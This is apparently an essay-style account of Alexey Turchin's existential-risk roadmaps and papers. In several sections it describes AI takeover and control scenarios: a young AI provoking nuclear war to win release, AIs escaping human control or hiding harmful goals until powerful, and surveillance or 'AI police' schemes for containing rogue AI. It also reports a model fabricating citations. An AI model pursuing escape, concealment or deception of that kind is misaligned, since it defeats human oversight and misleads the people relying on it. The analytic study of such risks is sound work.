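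An asteroid suits this scheme unusually well because it is a single external event that leaves other places untouched. Plan B would be much less useful against a hostile AI, which could follow people to their colonies through communication links. For global warming, Turchin thought the backup might be easier than the main plan, because cutting emissions requires many countries to cooperate and fertilising the ocean to absorb carbon does not. But starting the backup may weaken the case for cutting emissions, so the two plans can't simply be carried out one after the other.

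### The 2015 contest

In *Roadmap*, Turchin (2015) offered LessWrong readers $50 for each new way to prevent extinction, up to $500 in total. Each idea had to be rational, consistent with modern science and absent from the chart. He called this "reverse crowdfunding" and paid for it with money he earned from selling art.

Turchin was generous with the prizes. One reader won for suggesting the word "resilient" in place of "robust", because a resilient system can change how it works to keep going. Others won for suggesting shelters against biological hazards, education about risks, and the use of bureaucracy to hinder dangerous research. One winner asked for the money to go to charity, so Turchin sent $150 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He wanted the map to be as complete as possible and was paying for it himself. Partway through the discussion, he admitted that he had already spent twice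 his budget.

Turchin eventually added 21 ideas from the public to the chart, most of them under decentralised monitoring. In the discussion, one participant asked whether risk control could work without a central authority, as bitcoin does. Another replied that bitcoin needs only proof, while risk control needs someone who can make other people stop. In his 2018 article, Turchin accepted that weak enforcement was the main problem with the decentralised approach.

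Some readers criticised the chart as a whole. One advised Turchin to remove the dates, because AI could arrive much sooner or later than he assumed, which would upset everything else. Turchin called the point "really important" and asked how he could make the dates vaguer, but the chart still had date ranges in 2017. The reader was right, as the roadmap assumed strong AI around 2050, which now looks late.

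The same reader thought some entries were merely nice to have, and asked which extinction risk "planetary mining" would prevent. Turchin answered that he had added it for people who worry most about running out of oil and other resources, and that he didn't himself believe space mining would be useful without nanotechnology. This is a weakness of trying to include everything, since readers can't tell which entries the author takes seriously.

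Turchin more firmly rejected a reader's proposal for betting markets on catastrophes. He thought most people had strange ideas about extinction, which would dominate the prices. Others doubted that such markets could measure very small probabilities, and asked who would take the losing side of a bet with such a tiny return.

### The 2018 article

In 2018 Turchin turned the chart into an article for the journal *Human Prospect*, adding an argument common to all the plans. He argued that a catastrophe happens when a dangerous actor has a dangerous technology, such as a terrorist with a virus or a programmer who overestimates his control over an AI. As technology gets cheaper, more people can obtain it. Prevention therefore means keeping dangerous technology from dangerous actors in every country, because any country without controls becomes a haven. He concluded that every version of Plan A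 leads to much the same result, a global system of control based on AI and surveillance.

An example, again not Turchin's own, supports this reasoning. Suppose 1,000 groups could each destroy humanity, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance of extinction within a year is about 63%. If a control system stops 99% of the groups, ten remain, and the yearly chance falls to about 1%. Over a century, the chance is still about 63%, so when one failure is enough to cause extinction, even very good control only delays it.

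But the argument assumes that a small group can kill everyone. If none can, partial control may be enough. The control system is also dangerous. In the 2015 discussion, a reader called the idea of needing control of the whole world "extremely dangerous", and Turchin largely agreed. He wrote that the struggle over who would hold such power was itself a major global risk, and that he listed a totalitarian world government as a possible solution without advocating it. He gave only a few lines to an alternative, in which society becomes wiser faster than its technology becomes dangerous.

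Turchin proposed comparing plans by how much each reduces the risk per dollar. This depends on the plan's chance of success, whether it blocks other plans, and whether it could cause a catastrophe. A submarine refuge might beat a world government by this test, since it has a small chance of working but threatens nobody. Turchin didn't carry out the calculation, but he estimated the chance of success at 10% for some version of Plan A, 1% for Plan B and less than 0.01% for Plan C.

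Turchin distinguished three strategies. Someone can put everything into one plan, as Yudkowsky did with Friendly AI. Humanity can work on all the plans at once. Or an actor can choose plans that support one another, as Elon Musk did when his companies shared money and technology across AI, solar energy and a proposed colony on Mars. Turchin called Musk's plan the only comprehensive one known, but he doubted parts of it because he thought a colony would be expensive and fragile and would protect against few risks. He preferred to begin with public awareness and international cooperation, followed by a democratic "super-UN". Later, a limited "AI Nanny" that could not improve itself would help watch for dangers.

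Turchin acknowledged the plan's biggest gap, that it "has no agent". It describes what humanity as a whole could do, but humanity doesn't act as a single body. This is a serious problem for a roadmap, because a government or foundation reading it still has to work out which part it should carry out.

He soon applied the same scheme to the death of individuals. In *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality*, Turchin (2019) made Plan A fighting ageing, to keep a person alive until advanced AI arrives. Plan B is cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and Plan C is saving enough data about a person to reconstruct them. Plan D, "big world immortality", relies on the idea that in a large enough universe some copy of a person always survives. The scheme suits individual death better than extinction, because each person can act on the plans themselves.

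### Maps of extinction risks and of AI

Turchin made a companion chart of the dangers themselves. *A map typology of human extinction risks* sorts about 100 of them by mechanism and by the historical period in which each could happen, and grades them as main, possible or hypothetical. He hoped it would work like the periodic table and help predict risks nobody had noticed. The comparison is too flattering, because chemists could predict missing elements only by relying on how an element's position in the table indicates many of its properties. An empty cell in Turchin's chart may only mean that no such risk exists, though it is still a reasonable place to start looking. Michael Aird, a later writer on existential risk, included the typology in a list of ways to classify such risks.

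Turchin offered no prizes this time because he feared that money would make people "too creative" in inventing dangers. He asked readers to send dangerous ideas privately, or to mention only that they existed. He had already had to decide whether to publicize one such idea, his geologist friend's nuclear-powered version of Stevenson's probe, which he thought might become a cheap doomsday weapon for blackmail. He described it publicly, reasoning that the film *The China Syndrome* had already made a similar idea familiar.

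One reader objected that the chart mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation and with things that merely sound bad, such as fascism, and left out voluntary extinction. Turchin replied that collapse and dangerous ideologies make extinction more likely, and offered to put them in a separate row of "second level risks". That would have helped, because his probabilities also mixed extinction with collapse. He had chosen them to add up to about 50%, in line with earlier authors, including the astronomer Martin Rees. But Rees gave even odds that present civilisation would survive the century, which is a much weaker claim than even odds of extinction. And since Turchin fitted his figures to earlier guesses, his figures aren't further evidence for those guesses.

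He also drew two maps of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* (Turchin, 2015) sorts failures by the stage of development at which they would occur. An AI might cause a disaster before it starts to improve itself, although he thought this unlikely. It might also do so while its abilities are growing and it is escaping human control, or after it has taken over and begun to pursue badly chosen goals. His main sources were Yudkowsky's 2006 essay, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and two blogs, and he first presented the map in Russian at a LessWrong meetup in Moscow in June 2015. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), a journal article, later developed this sorting by stage.

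The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had argued that an AI's goals would probably go wrong before it became good at hiding them, which would give people a warning and a short time to intervene. Turchin objected that many goals look harmless until the AI becomes powerful. A thousand paperclips are useful and a trillion are pointless, but an AI trying to make 10^30 of them would threaten everyone. Its goal would be the same throughout, so people might never see it turn bad.

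Turchin's most unusual category was an AI that stops. It might finish everything it was built to do, or it might conclude that no facts can justify any goal and, if it could edit its own code, delete its goals. The second possibility is doubtful because an AI would judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has, and deleting them would usually work against those goals. One reader pointed out that even a friendly AI could cause a disaster by stopping if it was running all the machines.

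Turchin's companion map, *AGI Safety Solutions Map* (2015), covered remedies. It began as an illustration of *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that covers measures taken by society, external limits on an AI's behaviour, and safety built into its design. Turchin added the use of AI to create safe AI, combinations of several protections, and general requirements for any theory of safety. He also separated simple solutions, which people already know how to carry out, from complex ones that need years of research. In a version published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he described most simple solutions as weak but easy to implement, and complex ones as potentially much stronger but less likely to be ready in time.

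His example of a simple solution was "do not create any AI". It is simple to state, but in Yudkowsky's terms it is a unanimous strategy, one that a single defector can ruin. The map would have been more useful if Turchin had also sorted solutions by how many people must cooperate, since that often decides whether a simple measure is possible.

### A nest of arrows

The sharpest criticism was of the causal map, in which Turchin used arrows to show how one risk or event might lead to another. A reader asked whether Turchin would find such a chart convincing if it came from someone who wanted everyone to live like the Amish, with boxes reading "reject technology" and "turn to god". The reader added that massive nests of arrows rarely accompany good positions. There were also complaints that the map had no arrow from a benevolent AI to a malicious one, although even a very intelligent AI can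 make mistakes, and that it showed the Large Hadron Collider as something that might produce a "malicious" agent.

Turchin replied that he had covered AI's mistakes on another map and that this one was already too complex for more arrows. He said the malicious agent in the collider's case was a small black hole that starts to swallow the matter around it. On the main point, he said that any map or article rests on many assumptions, and that he didn't see how to show them all and keep the map readable.

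That doesn't answer the objection. An arrow on such a map means only that one thing could lead to another, which is true of almost any pair of events if the chain is long enough. To judge the arrow, a reader needs to know how likely the step is and why. This criticism applies less to the prevention roadmap, because a list of options can be useful even if most of them are poor. Turchin thought that each arrow on the causal map needed a whole page of explanation. The number of possible arrows grows much faster than the number of boxes, from 90 with ten boxes to 9,900 with a hundred. He said he had written some of those pages in his book on extinction, but its English translation was still a draft.

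## Journal papers and later views on AI, 2018 to 2026

Turchin had said that each arrow on his causal map needed a page of explanation. From 2018 he published some of that explanation in academic journals. His co-author was often David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe.

### AI catastrophes by level of capability

Turchin and Denkenberger's classification of AI catastrophes appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in May 2018. Turchin's 2015 map had already sorted AI failures by stage. The article also sorted them by cause, which might be a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company that puts profit before safety, a bug, an AI with the wrong goals, or several parties who each act sensibly but together produce an arms race. The classification was meant to help people use an AI's level to estimate roughly how much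 time they have to prepare, and the cause to identify whose behaviour they need to change.

*Narrow AI* is skilled in one field, perhaps beyond any human, but has no general intelligence. The main example is a computer virus that adapts itself to many kinds of hardware and tricks people into installing it. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined it scanning someone's email and writing a message that fits the conversation, such as one offering a new version of an article. They thought extinction could result if many viruses struck at once, or if one spread to nearly all computerised systems, at a time when people could no longer get food, heating or medicine without computers. They didn't expect it from a virus that affected only one kind of system.

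They added that antivirus companies might be able to prepare if such viruses appeared gradually, and that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack might leave no time for either.

*Young AI* is slightly more capable than people and has begun to improve itself, but it can't yet defeat everyone who might switch it off. This level was the article's main addition to earlier timelines. An AI built to make paperclips and a benevolent one would behave similarly at this level, because neither could pursue its final goal until it was secure. In one example, an AI provokes a nuclear war so that its operators will release it to help them fight.

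Turchin and Denkenberger thought a young AI would use crude methods because it would have little time before rivals appeared. If 100 teams build AGI at even intervals over two years, a new rival appears about every seven days. That figure depends heavily on the guesses behind it. They counted only about ten main players, which would make the interval about ten weeks. They also argued that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage, because it needn't use resources on hiding and fighting, and that it could put off any rebellion until it was far stronger. If so, a hurried young AI is less likely than a patient one, which would be harder to notice.

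*Mature AI* is AI that has taken control of the Earth. It might have no interest in people and move into space, where it could surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth in shadow. Even benevolent AIs could go to war with each other if one cared only about humans and another cared about all living things.

Most cells in the resulting table are empty, and Turchin and Denkenberger left estimating the relative probabilities to future work. They also omitted some scenarios from the text to avoid giving terrorists ideas. The classification is therefore more useful for checking whether a safety plan has overlooked something than for deciding what to work on first.

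The article has had some readers outside the field. An economics discussion paper on existential risk quotes its statement that AI is "millions of times more powerful than nuclear weapons". Turchin and Denkenberger gave no calculation or source for that figure, and it isn't clear what it measures. The citation shows that the article's weakest sentence had some influence, but it doesn't show that its classification did.

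### Why one safe AI is not enough

Most proposals for AI safety are about a particular AI, for example how to give it good goals or keep it confined. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, called these local solutions. Suppose one laboratory solves the problem completely. A second laboratory may not know the method, may find it too expensive, or may want an AI for attacking others. A global solution has to cover every AI that anyone might build. (Yudkowsky used "local" differently, for a strategy that a single team could carry out.)

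The article sorts global solutions mainly by how many advanced AIs the world ends up with.

The number of advanced AIs could be kept at zero if governments banned them or restricted something their developers need. Chip factories are the best candidate for restriction, because there were only about 200 in the world and each costs billions of dollars. But closing them would not remove existing chips, which might be enough to build advanced AI. A ban would also need an agency able to use force in any country. Turchin and colleagues thought this would amount to a world government, and that nobody would agree to it without some spectacular accident. They rejected the "no AI" option as ineffective, and also as unethical because people would lose the benefits of AI, though they had earlier listed a world without AI among the acceptable outcomes. The ethical objection needs more argument than they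 gave it, since they were comparing lost benefits with possible extinction.

Another possibility is a single AI that prevents anyone from building a second. If an American AI had to shut down a Chinese one, this could be an act of war, and even a stated intention to build such an AI might provoke an attack. Ben Goertzel had suggested a milder version, the "AI Nanny", which would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and control a worldwide surveillance system. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin tried to avoid this by looking for the simplest AI that could do the job. A simpler Nanny should be easier to control, but it is also more likely to miss a cleverer AI or lose to it, and somebody would still have to hold power over the whole world.

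A third approach is to have many AIs that watch one another. Together they would be more intelligent than any single rogue AI and could act as "AI police", much as an immune system attacks a cancerous cell. Because they would have different goals, one mistake in defining a goal would not decide the future. But the AIs might go to war, or one might kill everybody with a virus before the rest could react. Reaching this balance is also risky because it requires several teams to finish at about the same time. Bostrom had found that the danger grows with the number of competing teams, since some will neglect safety.

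Finally, people could become part of the AI, through brain implants or "uploads" (computer copies of human minds). In the simplest case there is no separate machine whose goals might conflict with its owner's, though the owner's goals may still conflict with everyone else's. The technology for uploading is also far away, and a system that contains people might later produce a more powerful AI that doesn't need them.

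Turchin and colleagues preferred local solutions that could spread safely. One was Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", in which superintelligence consists of many specialised tools without goals of their own. Others were organisations where people and AI work together, cheap ready-made AIs with built-in limits, and safety sold as a service, like antivirus software. Selling safety is attractive because developers who want an obedient AI have a selfish reason to buy it, but they can still give the AI a harmful goal.

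They noted that the main objection to Drexler's plan came from the writer Gwern, who argued that a tool becomes more efficient when it can act by itself, so its makers will be tempted to turn it into an agent. His objection has held up well, since AI companies now sell agents as ordinary products. Three of the five preferred options were meant to lead to some form of AI police. Turchin had reached a similar conclusion in his 2018 article on the prevention roadmap, where every version of Plan A ended in global surveillance.

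### Alien AI

Turchin (2008) argued in *Is SETI dangerous?* that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers listen for signals from other civilisations, could cause a catastrophe. He gave a talk on the idea in 2010, revised the text in 2013 and published it in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2018.

A later draft, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, sets out the scenario. Astronomers receive a signal that describes a computer and a program for it. People build the computer and run the program, which turns out to be an AI that can learn and improve itself. It aims to replicate, so it uses the Earth to send the same message onwards. In his 2010 talk, Turchin argued that this risk made listening much more dangerous than sending messages to the stars.

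Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* credited Fred Hoyle's story *A for Andromeda* with an earlier version of the idea, and the physicist Richard Carrigan had asked in 2006 whether SETI signals needed decontamination. Turchin's more distinctive claim was that a high proportion of signals might be dangerous. One reasonable argument for this is that a message will spread if it turns each recipient into a new transmitter, while a friendly greeting won't, so harmful messages could become common even if very few civilisations wrote one.

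The abstract of the 2008 version describes the scenario and the reasons to worry. The abstract of *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* (2018) also lists conditions the scenario depends on, including that aliens exist, that AI is possible, that a self-improving AI can start from a small program, and that physical travel between the stars is slow. This is an improvement, because a reader can now disagree with a particular step. It also makes the scenario look less likely. If five independent conditions each had an even chance of being true, all five would hold only about 3% of the time, and someone would still have to receive the message and run it.

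In *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called the idea "pretty implausible but not totally out of the question", which seems about right. Not running programs sent by aliens is at least an easy precaution. Turchin never proposed banning SETI, and he even suggested that it might save humanity.

### Long-term trajectories

Turchin also co-wrote, with thirteen others, *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong et al., 2019), a paper on what could happen to civilisation over millions or billions of years. They distinguished four kinds of future, in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through technology, or spreads into space. They thought the first was unlikely to last, partly because the Sun and other astronomical conditions will change. The names after Seth Baum's are in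 alphabetical order, so Turchin's place as thirteenth doesn't show how much he contributed.

The scheme covers more outcomes than the choice between immortality and catastrophe that Turchin and Batin had offered in 2012. It also makes the role of ethics explicit, whereas Turchin had mostly taken the priority of survival for granted in his roadmaps. Someone who values all future welfare equally might give priority to preventing extinction, preventing a permanent collapse, or speeding up space settlement. That person might even focus on people alive now, if nobody can predict how present actions will affect the distant future. Baum and colleagues did not endorse a single ethical view, and some of them disagreed with the one they used as an illustration.

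### Forecasts of dangerous AI

The classification article took its dates from a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Turchin soon came to think this was the wrong figure to plan around. An engineer needs to know the earliest time a bridge might collapse, and the average is of little use. Similarly, if safety researchers aim to be ready by the median date, they have a 50% chance of being too late.

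He made this argument in several versions of one paper. The public draft, *[Draft for commenting] Near-Term AI risks predictions*, has the boldest date, predicting that neural networks would reach human level in 2022 if the trend of the previous five years continued. The version published in the journal *Futures* in 2019, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, put the earliest date 10 to 20 years away. The reviewers had advised Turchin to remove specific dates, in case these encouraged governments to pursue powerful AI. He restored them in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), reasoning that governments had already committed themselves. There he gave a 10% chance of dangerous AI before 2030 and conceded that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed.

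The paper's title is more alarming than its estimate. Turchin read the 2017 survey as showing that experts' probability of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year and reached almost 15% before 2030. He gave a lower figure for dangerous AI, although he thought AI could become dangerous before it matched people in everything.

His five "partly independent" reasons were faster hardware, better neural networks, expert surveys, historical growth curves that shoot upwards around 2030, and an argument related to the Doomsday argument. The surveyed experts presumably knew about the hardware and the networks, so the first three reasons overlap considerably. The last argument relies on growth in the number of people who think about AI. If that number doubles every five years until the research ends, three quarters of them will live in the final decade, so any one of them should expect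 the end to be near. But a researcher in 1990 could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong. Most of the support for his view comes from the evidence on hardware and neural networks.

Turchin defined dangerous AI broadly to include an AI that acts independently and defeats people in most conflicts, an AI that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to create, and a state that combines AI with surveillance and nuclear weapons. He argued that an AI needs less and less intelligence to kill everyone, because people keep building more powerful tools that it could use.

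At the end of 2026, three years of the forecast period remain. AI agents can now write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which is a step towards the first kind of dangerous AI, but none has shown that it could defeat people in most conflicts. No single outcome can refute a 10% forecast, but planning for the 2020s now looks much wiser than planning for 2061.

### Everyday AI and digital immortality

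Turchin has also written about the faults of existing AI systems. In *avturchin's shortform* on LessWrong, he described asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, for a full list of Bostrom's publications. The model began inventing titles at around the seventieth item. He then told it to predict how likely each item was to be invented and to leave out the doubtful ones. From this informal test of one list, he estimated that the method cut errors about tenfold. One reader asked whether he had compared it with simply telling the model not to invent things. The method failed when someone tried to use it to trace an obscure quotation from a novel.

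In another post he warned about medical advice from AI, a risk that doesn't require the AI to be superintelligent or hostile. An AI had convinced a friend of his that she was having a heart attack, and she spent a night in hospital, where doctors found nothing. Turchin worried that an AI can sound like a doctor and demand urgent tests, then use the results to suggest more exotic diagnoses.

His larger project has been digital immortality. In his 2019 plan for individuals, saving data about a person was Plan C, behind fighting ageing and cryonics. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) called a version of this the only immortality technology that "actually works as of 2024". A sideload is a model of a living person, made by giving a language model a book-length description of them, which the person then corrects over many rounds.

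This uses the word "immortality" loosely. A good sideload might answer questions as its subject would, but the subject still dies. Whether anything of that person survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and improving the prompt can't answer that question.

*Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk*, a 2026 post very probably by Turchin, described a harder case because Kiriluk, an organiser of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, had died in 2022 and could no longer correct the model. With his mother's permission, the author assembled about 4,000 pages of messages, scientific papers and memories, and instructed the AI agent Claude Code to play him. The agent keeps a memory of its conversations and restarts every half hour to choose its next action. Running it costs a little over $100 a month, and someone has to correct its errors every day. It often forgets things and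 keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate.

Kiriluk's closest friend thought the model conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately, while others reacted badly to the idea. The friend's opinion is some evidence of accuracy, but he may have been biased because he had wanted the model to exist. A better test would be to mix the model's messages with real ones it had not been given and ask people who knew Kiriluk to tell them apart.

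A commenter argued that such a character almost certainly feels nothing, because a language model can learn shortcuts for talking about feelings without having them. The author largely agreed, saying that a person has many moments of sight, sound and bodily sensation every second, whereas the model writes a text about the past few minutes. He suggested that the living person in the conversation "donates" the experience through empathy, and compared this to the strong empathy novelists feel for their characters. On this view, the model may comfort the people who talk to it, but no one inside it has been saved from death.

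Digital copies also depend on whoever runs them. A chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, who died at 32, had been available since 2016. In his shortform, avturchin reported that the company behind it appeared to have quietly withdrawn the public version in 2024. He apparently also proposed, in a reply, making all personal sideloads open source. That would make them harder to delete but would also publish the private letters and memories that make them convincing, many of which involve other living people.
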